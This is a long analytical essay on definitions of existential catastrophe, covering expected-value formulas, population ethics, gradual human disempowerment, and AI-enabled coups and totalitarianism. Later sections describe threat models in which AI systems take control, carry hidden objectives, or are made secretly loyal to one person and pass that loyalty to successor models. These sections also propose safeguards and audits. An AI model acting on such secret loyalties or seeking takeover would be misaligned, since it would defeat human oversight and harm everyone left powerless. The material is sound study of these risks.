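Greaves's own approach has an awkward consequence for past events. Suppose a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and everybody knew about it. The evidence in 2023 would already include the dictatorship, so supposing that it happened would not lower the expected value of the future. Judged by that evidence, it would not be an existential catastrophe. Greaves answers that we should judge an event by the evidence from before it occurred.

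Another solution is to use objective chances, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord do. An objective chance depends on the situation rather than on anyone's evidence, like a fair coin's even chance of landing heads. President Kennedy's estimate that the Cuban Missile Crisis had between a one-in-three and an even chance of ending in nuclear war could be read as a claim about objective chance. The chance of escaping the secret dictatorship was close to zero from the day it became permanent, and the leak didn't reduce it. But biology, psychology and political science may give different chances for the same event, and it is unclear which to use. Greaves leans toward evidential probabilities for that reason, but doesn't claim to have settled the matter.

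### How large and how lasting the loss must be

Greaves suggests setting α at 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. She doesn't mind the vagueness, because the ordinary idea of an existential catastrophe is just as vague. The choice matters for partly good futures. Suppose groups with different values divide up the reachable universe. A tyranny worth 5% as much as a good civilization gets 60% of it, and good civilizations get the rest. The future is then worth 43 out of 100, a loss of 57%, which is an existential catastrophe if α is 50% but not if it is 90%.

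Any threshold will also miss losses that build up slowly. Ten events that each destroy a fifth of the remaining expected value would leave only about 11% of it. None would count as an existential catastrophe by itself, even with α at 50%, though one could try to treat the whole decline as a single event.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, questions whether the loss needs to be drastic. In its main example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of causing human extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the danger but permanently reduce the value of civilization by 5%, through authoritarian control and a loss of cultural and moral diversity. If a good future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without this government and 95 with it. Someone trying only to minimize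 existential risk would choose the government, even though it lowers the expected value of the future.

Forethought proposes that people who care about the long-term future also work on "grand challenges", where decisions could change its expected value by as little as 0.1%. Greaves's approach can accommodate this, because she already measures losses on a continuous scale and uses α only to determine which ones to call existential catastrophes. How much that term leaves out depends on how often partial losses happen. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the argument, thought that most of the bad arrangements that could become permanent would leave less than 10% of the value, which would make them existential catastrophes anyway. Nobody has good evidence on this point. The commenter accepted that an even division of the universe between good and bad civilizations would be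 an exception.

Greaves also considers how long the damage must last. She imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, all living in torment. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and by 2200 life is back to normal. With enough victims, this would reduce expected value as much as extinction would. Greaves thinks it may be useful to exclude such cases, which are unrealistic, and her preferred definition requires "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity".

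Adding "permanent" need not bring back Cotton-Barratt and Ord's problem about the regime that people might escape, as long as permanence is also defined in terms of expectation. The dictatorship's takeover makes the outlook for every later century much worse, while the sadist's case leaves the outlook for the centuries after 2200 unchanged.

Under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, an existential catastrophe need not be permanent. If people under the dictatorship escape and recover, the catastrophe still happened, but it was followed by an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that greatly increases expected value. In the example with invented numbers, escape raises the expected value from 5.95 to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call the chance of such an event "existential hope", and they think the origin of life was probably a real case. Greaves lists well-behaved advanced AI as a possible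 future one.

If instead the last hope of escape disappears, Cotton-Barratt and Ord count that as a second existential catastrophe. That classification is right only if life under the regime has almost no value. If the dictatorship is worth 5, losing the chance of escape lowers the expected value from 5.95 to 5, a loss of 16%. If it is worth nothing, the expected value falls from 1 to 0. That would qualify as an existential catastrophe because humanity would lose all the value it had left, even though the loss is one unit, compared with 99 from the original takeover.

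Existential hope and existential risk often describe the same uncertainty. Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to lead to a future worth 100 or one worth 5, so the expected value is 52.5. Success would raise the expected value by 47.5, a eucatastrophe, and failure would lower it by the same amount, a catastrophe. Anything that makes success more likely both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope. The symmetry disappears if success is already 99% likely, because success would then raise the expected value by less than 1, while failure would lower it by about 94.

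### What the future is worth

All these calculations assume that a good future is worth far more than extinction. Total utilitarianism holds that the value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives. The assumption follows easily from this view, because the future could contain vast numbers of happy people. Other theories of population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people, lead to other conclusions. Mogensen (2023) examines a wide range of these theories in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*.

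Many people find it plausible that adding a miserable life makes the world worse but adding a happy one doesn't make it better. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry. It seems to favor extinction, because any long future will contain some miserable lives, and the happy ones would do nothing to make up for them. Mogensen argues that this is a mistake. Suppose a world contains only Afryea, who has a welfare of 5. Under the asymmetry, adding Beom-seok with a welfare of 1 is neutral. But a world where both have 4 is better than one where they have 5 and 1, since it has more total welfare and shares it equally. The world with two 4s is therefore not worse than the world with Afryea alone, even though Afryea has lost a unit of welfare and adding Beom-seok was supposed to be neutral.

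By the same reasoning, an added happy life can cancel out a gain as well as a loss. People who accept the asymmetry may therefore be unable to say that human survival is either better or worse than extinction. In that case Greaves's formula gives them no answer, because it subtracts the value of one outcome from that of another, and the two can't be compared. They may still have good reason to prevent extinction for the sake of people alive today. In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Lewis (2018) gave no weight to creating happy people and roughly estimated that even fairly small reductions in the risk could be highly cost-effective.

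In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas study theories that include ones ranking outcomes by average welfare. They use "existential catastrophe" to mean any event in the near future that would drastically reduce the number of people who will ever live, so they can ask how bad a catastrophe would be on each theory without changing what counts as one. If outcomes are ranked by average welfare, the answer can depend on people and animals far away. Extra lives raise the average only if they go better than the lives that exist anyway, and the more of those there are, the less difference the extra lives make.

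The future might be worth less than nothing. Forethought considers the view that there is a limit to how good the world can be but no limit to how bad. If a pleasant civilization in one solar system is close to the upper limit, filling the rest of the universe with happy people would add very little, but filling it with suffering would be about 10²² times as bad as the pleasant civilization is good, because roughly that many stars are within reach. Even a minuscule chance of such suffering would then make humanity's survival bad in expectation.

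Greaves's formula breaks down on this view. Suppose the future has an expected value of −10, extinction has a value of 0, and α is 90%. The right-hand side of the formula is then −9. An event that changes nothing gives 0 on the left, which is greater than −9, so it counts as an existential catastrophe. Extinction gives −10, which is less than −9, so it does not count. Greaves does not intend the formula for such cases. She says that extinction works as a yardstick only if it would be enormously bad, and that people who don't think it would be will need a different one. For those who think humanity's harm to animals outweighs the good it does, she suggests measuring catastrophes by the value of human lives alone.

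Averaging over possible futures raises problems. Wilkinson (2022), in *The unexpected value of the future*, considers probability distributions so spread out that they have no average, which would make "a large fraction of the expected value" meaningless. Someone might also reject averaging in order to give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Suppose survival offers an 85% chance of a future worth 100 and a 15% chance of one worth −400. The expected value is 25, which is better than extinction. A cautious rule that squares the 85%, reducing it to about 72%, values the same prospect at about −39. Mogensen discusses, but doesn't accept, an argument that a rule of this sort should lead people who care only about the moral value of outcomes to prefer human extinction. Greaves allows readers to replace expected value with whatever rule they think correct, so the same event may count as an existential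 catastrophe under one rule and not another.

### Survivors and successors

Under Greaves's formula, whether replacing humanity with AI successors is an existential catastrophe depends on how valuable the successors' future is. If AI systems kill everyone and build a civilization worth 60, the future loses 40% of its value, which is too little to count as an existential catastrophe if α is 50% or 90%. Killing eight billion people would still be a monstrous crime, but their deaths barely change a sum that covers billions of years. Forethought describes the opposite case, an existential catastrophe that some humans survive. A superintelligence takes power and creates a nearly worthless future but keeps some humans, much as people have conserved giant pandas.

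A central question is therefore whether an AI civilization would be worth 60 or close to zero, and people disagree about it. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, found that some speakers hoped machines would carry Earth's life and humanity's legacy into space, while others saw AI as causing humanity to lose its agency and die out. Mogensen describes two reasons to care about humanity's survival that lead to different judgements of successors. People who want to conserve what already exists will ask how much the successors resemble present-day humans in body and mind. Those who care more about which values govern the future may accept very alien descendants, provided they became alien for good reasons.

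Carlsmith put the probability at 95% that permanent, unintended disempowerment of humanity by AI would be an existential catastrophe, though he said he hadn't thought about that number very much. He was unconvinced by the hopeful theory that all sufficiently intelligent beings come to want what is truly good, because a program built to lose at chess would not start trying to win if it became more intelligent. He was less sure about other grounds for optimism, such as that the AI systems might be conscious and enjoy their lives. Anyone more hopeful than Carlsmith about AI successors should give a lower figure, even if they expect the same events.

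Defenders of the broad definition don't deny any of this. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that "value" stands for whatever people care about, and Carlsmith invites readers to substitute their own definition. Defenders can reply that nobody can set priorities without judging what is valuable. A government that does more to prevent extinction than to prevent permanent tyranny has decided, at least implicitly, that extinction is worse or easier to prevent. If it thinks extinction is worse, it has made a value judgement, even though the term "human extinction" doesn't contain one.

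This is right as a point about priorities, but it doesn't help people understand each other's probabilities. Suppose two researchers both see a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone and then build a rich and strange civilization, and neither sees any other serious danger. One thinks that civilization would be worth 5 and reports an existential risk of 20%. The other thinks it would be worth 60 and reports a risk of zero. They agree about what will happen, but anyone who saw only the two figures would think they disagreed about how dangerous AI is.

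If researchers named the outcomes separately, two of them could both report a 20% risk of extinction even if they disagreed about what a machine civilization would be worth. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts irreversible collapse, permanent disempowerment and human extinction among existential catastrophes. It uses "existential AI risk" for the loss of humanity's potential in general and "AI extinction risk" only for human extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer the broad definition, but they also advise people to say "extinction risk" wherever that term will do, because everyone understands it.

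## Existential catastrophe as permanent loss of human control

Under another definition, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe when it permanently loses meaningful influence over its own future, even if everyone survives in comfort. If AI systems permanently took control of the world's governments, armies and companies but treated people well, that would be an existential catastrophe under this definition. Under the broad definition, it would depend on how valuable the resulting civilization was.

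One argument for this definition is that permanently losing control to AI systems would leave people unable to correct mistakes. People can sometimes remove a cruel or incompetent government, but they would have no remedy if those systems began to treat them badly. The philosopher Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, adds that such a loss could make extinction more likely. At present, people who care whether humanity survives make many of the decisions that affect its survival, and AI systems might not care.

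Like the extinction definition, this one avoids some disputes about successors, because people can agree that humanity has lost control without agreeing on the value of a machine civilization. It also covers extinction, which ends all human influence. Dung gives extinction as an example of permanent disempowerment in *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*.

But the definition can make a disputed claim look settled. Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI ends with two steps, that AI systems disempower all of humanity and that this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that a critic could deny the last step, for instance because humanity's replacements might be wiser and more numerous. If existential catastrophe means disempowerment, the last step is true by definition, but the critic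 can still ask why this kind of catastrophe would be so bad.

"Loss of control" can also mean several things. Bales distinguishes domination, in which AI systems have illegitimate power over people; incapacitation, in which people can no longer build good lives for themselves; and disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilization. Prosperous people with no say in the future would be disenfranchised but not incapacitated. Disenfranchisement comes closest to what this definition requires. But Bales doesn't count humanity as disenfranchised while even one human dictator directs civilization, so permanent rule by a few people who command AI would not qualify, although almost everyone would have lost their say.

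AI systems could also gain power without taking any from people. Bales compares this to a researcher who becomes rich by curing cancer, which leaves other people healthier and more capable. He thinks AI systems would have the most reason to control people while they were strong enough to do it but still needed human labor or were vulnerable to human interference. A more capable system might later leave people alone, making the disempowerment temporary.

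### Decisive and accumulative risk

Ord expects an existential catastrophe to have a clear turning point. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes a passage in which Ord uses "catastrophe" for "a single decisive event" rather than several events that are bad in total. He writes that an existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". A superintelligence that seized power over a weekend would fit this description well.

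The decisive hypothesis is Kasirzadeh's name for the usual picture, in which superintelligence causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or ruins humanity's potential. Her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that many smaller disruptions from AI weaken society over time until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. In the accumulative case, the combined damage comes from many AI systems that each harm some part of society, rather than from one system that reaches into every part of it.

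She uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another, to explain how this happens. A disturbance in one part spreads to others that depend on it, and some effects feed back and strengthen their own causes. For example, a government might use AI to watch its citizens, meet resistance, and respond with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions further. Eventually the system reaches a threshold where a small disturbance causes a sudden change.

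Kasirzadeh's main scenario, "the perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. The acronym stands for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. By then, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake images and personalized propaganda have made it hard for people to agree on basic facts. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Financial markets collapse, riots break out, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

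A society with more trust and a steadier economy might have recovered from the same attack. This is why Kasirzadeh thinks harms that look merely social can matter for existential risk. The scenario combines gradual weakening with a decisive moment, the cyberattack, so it is less opposed to Ord's view than the names of the two hypotheses suggest.

History is some evidence against Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, since many civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity or preventing later ones from developing. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that became global. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but not that economies and supply chains will stop recovering from them, since most recovered from this one.

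The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People who see a danger also organize against it, but in her surveillance example even their resistance leads to more surveillance. Her diagram allows for temporary recoveries, but the overall trend is toward greater fragility. Her hypothesis would gain support if societies took longer to recover from each successive AI-related shock, and it would lose support if the shocks continued but recovery took no longer. Kasirzadeh says researchers still need to work out which warning signs to look for and check their models against historical data.

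Even if she is right, nobody has to change their definition of existential catastrophe. Her hypothesis is about how a catastrophe comes about, and the scenario threatens an irreversible collapse, which Ord already counts as existential. A gradual loss of control is harder to fit under the older definitions because society might never collapse.

### How institutions could stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well both because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions can't function without human work and thought. It also suggests that this dependence may matter more than voting or consumer choice, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

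In the United States, pay for labor has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. Companies therefore depend on people as workers and as customers. If AI becomes better and cheaper at nearly all work, companies that keep human staff will lose business to those that don't. Wages will stop being households' main source of income, and companies will have less reason to produce what households want.

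Governments depend on people for taxes, administration and security. A state that wants a productive workforce has a reason to educate it, and a ruler who mistreats the population risks a mutiny by soldiers drawn from it. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies and relies on automated police has less to fear from its citizens and less to gain by helping them. Culture depends on people too. An ideology that destroys its followers usually dies out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

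The best evidence for this mechanism comes from "rentier states", which get much of their income from oil or other resources instead of from taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such governments have less need to respond to their citizens. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI before governments lose interest in their citizens, repeats the argument and adds that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, whose comparative wealth makes them better examples of countries where people live comfortably with little political power. Norway is a partial counterexample. It was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, though it still taxes its citizens heavily.

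Institutions may not be able to keep each other in check, because relying on one to correct another can simply move the burden to the second. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the state for money just as the state stopped depending on them. They would be economically secure only as long as the government continued to treat them well.

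Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while their share of economic and political influence shrinks toward zero. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which are flourishing artistically but have little influence within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. This could end in extinction. They quote Critch's 2024 estimate of an additional 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control of Earth to AI in a way that leads to human extinction.

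Gradual disempowerment doesn't require AI systems to seek power, because it could happen even if every system did what its owner asked. Thorstad's main criticism therefore doesn't apply to it, since he is criticizing arguments that AI systems will seek power. He accepts that power would help with many goals, but he doesn't think this is enough to show that AI systems would pursue it by any means. Money would help with many of his own goals, and he still wouldn't rob a bank. Anyone predicting catastrophe from power-seeking must show that AI systems would pursue power even if doing so permanently disempowered humanity, and he thinks the leading arguments fail to show this.

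This scenario requires competition to be stronger than human resistance, which Jedlička doubts. English textile workers known as the Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and screenwriters have more recently gone on strike for rules on the use of AI. He notes that the workers now at risk are often highly skilled and may be better able to organize. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to follow different paths because their institutions differ, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of control less likely.

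Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons to expect resistance to fail. Governments could use AI to predict and stop protests, and countries that limited AI to protect their citizens' influence might fall behind countries that didn't. The second reason is more important, because humanity would keep some influence if even one major power kept its institutions responsive and remained strong enough to protect them. Jedlička acknowledges that the Luddites' direct effect was often short-lived, but a movement that fails to stop a technology may still change the terms on which people use it.

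### Four outcomes and a separate branch

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, which appeared in October 2026, distinguishes outcomes by what people lose and whether they can get it back.

| Outcome | What it means |
|---|---|
| Recoverable disruption or catastrophe | Harm may be enormous, but humanity can still recover |
| Irreversible civilizational collapse | People may survive, but permanently lose the capacity to maintain or rebuild a viable civilization |
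| Permanent human disempowerment | People may survive and even prosper, but permanently lose meaningful influence over civilization and any realistic way to regain it |
| Human extinction | No living humans remain |

The last three are existential catastrophes. They can overlap and don't happen in a set order. Humanity might recover from a disaster that killed billions, and it might be permanently disempowered even with a healthy population of ten billion.

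Many people would estimate existential risk by asking how likely a global catastrophe is and then how likely humanity is to survive and recover from it. This misses any permanent loss that happens without such a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore adds a second branch to the calculation:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(existential outcome, given catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without catastrophe)

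The paper gives no estimates, but a hypothetical example shows why the second branch matters. If there is a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe and one in five such catastrophes leads to an existential outcome, the first branch contributes 2%. If there is also a 5% chance that people gradually and permanently lose control without any such catastrophe, the total is 7%, and leaving out the second branch would treat that 5% as zero.

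The branches separate outcomes for counting, but the causes of those outcomes can interact. In response to a war, governments might hand emergency powers to AI systems and never take them back. That would be permanent disempowerment, but it would belong to the first branch because a catastrophe preceded it.

### Dating and limiting a slow catastrophe

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a risk that involves many agents and has no single defining event. If nobody can say when the catastrophe happened, it may seem odd to call it an event, and a law or company policy that applies only after "loss of control" would be difficult to use.

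The Roman Republic ended, even though historians have the same difficulty dating its end. A gradual loss of control becomes permanent when people no longer have a realistic way to reverse it, even if they find this out much later. Suppose the chance that people could regain control falls from 95% in 2030 to 60% in 2040 and 5% in 2050. Most of the loss then happens in the 2040s, although no single day makes much difference. A sudden takeover can leave people just as uncertain, as in Greaves's examples of dictatorship.

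If manipulation, job losses and surveillance can all contribute to an existential catastrophe, someone could call almost any misuse of AI an existential risk. Kasirzadeh accepts that some social harms have no existential implications, but she leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, so her hypothesis gives little guidance about which harms to exclude.

A partial solution is to separate the catastrophe from what many writers call existential risk factors, which make it more likely. A biased hiring program harms the people it rejects, but it contributes little to permanent disempowerment if they can sue and the company can replace it. A law that prevented courts from reviewing any decision by an AI system would contribute more, even if the decisions were good at first, because it would remove a way to correct later mistakes. Neither would be an existential catastrophe by itself. Kulveit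 and colleagues reserve that term for a situation in which humans can't meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes.

### Disempowerment that people choose

People often give up control. A patient lets a surgeon operate, and a driver follows satellite navigation. Bales gives the example of a basketball team whose players agree to let their coach decide how they train, and benefit from it. He also points out that a cruel dictator's loss of control would be different from a democracy's, though he doesn't try to settle which kinds of disempowerment are undesirable.

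Defenders of the control definition can reply that these arrangements are reversible, since the patient can choose another surgeon and the team can fire its coach. A generation that permanently gave control to AI would be deciding for everyone born later, including people who would have refused. This is a strong argument against making the decision permanent, but it doesn't prove that the result would be a catastrophe. If a wise AI government were worth 95 on the earlier scale and a future under human control were worth 100, the handover would be an existential catastrophe under the control definition but not under the broad one. Someone who finds that absurd should keep "permanent disempowerment" as a description and argue separately about how bad it would be.

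It can also be hard to tell whether people have really chosen to give up control. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases of each kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations on which users had given feedback, moderate or severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although this could reflect a change in who gave feedback.

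Users rated these conversations more highly than average. But some who had sent personal messages that Claude wrote for them later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Approval at the time is therefore weak evidence that someone would endorse giving up control after thinking it over. The study provides much less evidence about humanity's control of its future. It mostly measured the potential for harm in single conversations, whereas Sharma and colleagues describe the loss in *Gradual Disempowerment* as more permanent, structural and pervasive.

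### What an observer could measure

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* represents human agency as a number from 0 to 1, but it offers no way to calculate it and leaves open whose influence should count. Kulveit and colleagues suggest more concrete measures. In the economy, these include AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions AI systems make, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. In culture, they suggest tracking how much widely consumed content comes mainly from AI. In politics, they suggest tracking the complexity of new laws, the use of AI in courts and security forces, and whether democratic processes still affect outcomes.

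The last measure is more useful than counting elections. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative paper, imagines elections continuing for decades while representatives only approve what algorithms recommend. Someone who checked only whether people could vote would not notice that their representatives had stopped making the decisions.

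Most of these measures track how much influence people have today, not whether they could regain influence they had lost. Suppose AI systems decide 80% of welfare claims in one country, but when a court rules against them, officials change the system within a month. In another country, AI systems decide only 30% of claims, but nobody in the government understands the software and no other supplier can replace it. The second country would find it harder to take decisions back, even though it has handed over fewer of them.

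To test whether people are losing control, observers could collect cases in which a legislature, court or vote went against an AI system's recommendation or the interests of the companies that depend on it. They could then record how often the decision took effect and how long that took. They could also ask a tax office or electricity network to work without its AI systems for a few days each year, and see whether doing so was becoming more expensive or dangerous. To judge whether people still had bargaining power, they could track the share of government revenue that came from human workers and the number of human soldiers and police whose refusal would stop an order.

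The tests would have to include important decisions. A government that could make minor administrative decisions but couldn't shut down a military AI system would have regained very little control. Observers would also have to look beyond one country, since people who had lost control at home might get help from a country where people had kept it.

A successful reversal on an important matter would be good evidence that people could still recover control at that time. Failed attempts would be weaker evidence that the loss was permanent, because a later attempt might succeed. To conclude that it was permanent, an observer would also need a reason to expect later attempts to fail. One such reason would be that nobody could run essential services without the AI systems, those systems could defeat any revolt, and no independent country was strong enough to intervene.

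## AI-enabled political and military power under each definition

A dictator might command AI systems that obey every order and that no revolt could defeat. The definitions differ more on this case than on any other. Humanity would not be extinct and a human would still be in charge, but everyone else might be as powerless as they would be after an AI takeover.

Some writers treat oppression by people as separate from existential risk. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) uses "x risk" to mean extinction risk. He thinks any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and he is more afraid of people who use AI "to oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans". Under Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, worldwide oppression that nobody could ever end would also be an existential catastrophe.

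*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) includes a "stable unremovable totalitarian regime" among existential risks. It places AI surveillance that gives authoritarian governments control over hundreds of millions of people one class lower, among catastrophic risks, because humanity could recover from it. Under this classification, a surveillance state would become an existential catastrophe if it covered the world and nobody could remove it, even if daily life under it stayed the same.

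None of the definitions settles whether such a catastrophe would be an *AI* catastrophe, because that depends on its causes. Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy has classes for killings that states, companies and individuals intend, so it covers a massacre by obedient AI. Carlsmith's estimate covers only disempowerment that people did not intend. A reasonable test is whether the outcome would have been about as likely without AI. Dictators have murdered millions of people without AI, but none has ruled the world or founded a regime that could not fall. If AI made either possible, it would be odd not to count it as a cause.

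### Why rulers have needed other people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the premise that dictators depend on other people's cooperation, since no dictator can personally arrest, tax or shoot a whole population. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can resign or talk to the press, and workers can strike. In August 1991, Soviet hard-liners sent tanks into Moscow to stop the country's reforms, but their coup collapsed within days, partly because troops would not attack the Russian parliament.

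*Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar 2025), a profile for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, makes the same point about large projects. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and anyone who needs that many helpers has to convince them that the work is at least acceptable. AI systems that could replace soldiers, officials and engineers would remove the need to convince them.

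A plotter could stage a coup without automating a whole army. Davidson and colleagues count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, some by tiny forces. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Small groups succeed when the rest of the army does not intervene. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. A few battalions of robots would lack that loyalty unless someone had trained them to have it.

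Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which a few people could come to command such a force:

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A president argues that military robots should obey him because he is the commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and his orders, but never make clear which comes first.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company replaces the research staff with AI systems and tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation does the same to its successors, until the army buys some of them.
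- **Exclusive access.** A handful of officials or executives keep the best AI for themselves. They use it to hack the army's autonomous weapons, or to design and build their own in secret.

They said in April 2025 that all three depended on AI much more advanced than any that existed then. Some of their other scenarios need no robots. Governments rarely use many of their legal powers because they lack the staff, but cheap AI labor would let a president enforce every minor law against his opponents. He could also replace the officials who run elections with AI systems loyal to him.

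None of this requires AI systems to seek power themselves. Better alignment could make a coup easier, since a technique that makes an AI reliably pursue its developers' aims can also make it reliably pursue one person's. If alignment fails unnoticed, the plotter may take power and then lose it to the AI systems used in the coup. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post about the paper, thought that a coup attempt would make this kind of AI takeover much easier, because the plotter has to trust the AI to seize power and can't easily use other people to control it during the attempt.

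### Safeguards against a coup

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to follow the law, to refuse to help with coups, and to refuse to insert secret loyalties into other systems. They also propose that no single person should control enough military AI systems to overthrow the government. Orders could pass through several officials, as they do now, or need approval from several senior officials, perhaps with a judge able to veto the orders. They also want armies to use systems from more than one company when developing their AI, so that secret loyalties inserted by one executive could not spread through the whole force.

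Outside auditors would look for those loyalties, and they would need to do more than query the finished model. In one experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. The teams with access to the training data found it, but a team that could only query the model did not. Security inside AI companies would have to guard against the companies' own chief executives. Different teams could control different stages of development, and several people could keep a digital fingerprint of each finished model to check whether anyone had altered it.

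Other proposals would spread power more widely. Companies would tell governments what their unreleased models can do, and share the strongest ones with legislators and auditors as well as the executive branch. Governments would avoid merging all advanced AI work into a single national project unless they needed one to reduce other dangers.

The instruction to follow the law is the hardest to write. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may both claim that the law supports them, and an AI system may be unable to check what either tells it. A leader with powerful AI advisers could also search for a legal argument that the army's AI systems would accept but human officers would have dismissed. If developers make the systems refuse whenever they are unsure, an army may find them useless and buy others.

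Davidson and colleagues accept that a leader planning a coup can try to remove the safeguards first. But they argue that some safeguards can't be removed without the consent of others, and that many would-be dictators are opportunists who would never act without an easy chance. They add that powerful people have their own reason to support strong rules, since none of them can be sure of ending up in charge.

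### Could such a regime last forever?

In a chapter called *The Totalitarian Threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan studied what ended the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century. In extracts published by Econlib (2005), he notes that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than thirteen years before foreign armies destroyed it. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its citizens after Stalin died, and the Communist Party fell from power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let people in China return to fairly normal lives. Caplan asks whether these regimes were bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky. If it was lucky, future dictators could learn from their predecessors' mistakes.

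Clare (2024) writes in *Risks of stable totalitarianism* that competition from other countries, resistance at home, and trouble over succession have limited how long totalitarian regimes last. He thinks AI could help a regime overcome all three. But AI wouldn't affect all three in the same way, and a regime that overcame only two could still fall to the third.

Resistance at home is the limit that AI would weaken most directly. Hadshar argues that if machines did all economic and military work, people could no longer resist by withholding labor or threatening force. A surveillance system that could read every message might also detect a conspirator before he recruited anyone. But removing people's leverage requires very thorough automation, because as long as a regime needs people to repair power lines or run chip factories, some of them can shut it down. The ruling circle might also split,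 although Davidson and colleagues point out that a dictator could eventually replace even his closest allies with AI.

Caplan writes that "succession is the key to longevity", since a regime needs heirs who will keep its system going. While free countries exist, a regime will fall behind unless its future leaders learn from them, but what those leaders learn may turn them into reformers. Clare and Hadshar both suggest that a ruler could avoid this problem by having AI systems preserve his aims after he dies. If such a system had continued to enforce Mao's program, Deng could not have changed course.

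But an AI strong enough to overrule a dictator's successors is probably strong enough to overrule the dictator. He might therefore prefer one that obeys whoever holds office. That would be safer for him, but it would not solve the succession problem, because the AI would obey a reformer just as readily. To solve it, he would have to trust an AI that could overrule him more than dictators have usually trusted anyone.

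Foreign competition would be the hardest limit to remove, because AI also strengthens the regime's rivals. Davidson and colleagues say that if the plotters controlled only one state, other countries could keep them from making their rule permanent, unless treaties against interference also became permanent. A coup in the country that leads in AI would be more dangerous, because that country might then dominate the others. Hadshar describes how an economy that outgrew all others for long enough could end up with more than 99% of the world's resources, though she lists this among her more speculative routes. A poorer country with nuclear weapons could still resist unless the leading country found a defense against them. Clare considers world domination by a single totalitarian power unlikely.

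Weakening these limits would make a regime last longer without necessarily making it permanent. Suppose a dictatorship has a 2% chance of falling each year. It has an even chance of surviving for about 34 years, and less than two chances in a billion of surviving for a thousand. If AI reduced the yearly chance to 0.1%, the regime would have a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years but only about one chance in 22,000 of lasting ten thousand. Humanity could exist for millions of years. A regime would deprive people of most of that future only if its yearly chance of falling kept declining toward zero, or if it did something irreversible while it lasted, such as claiming the rest of the solar system and beyond for its supporters.

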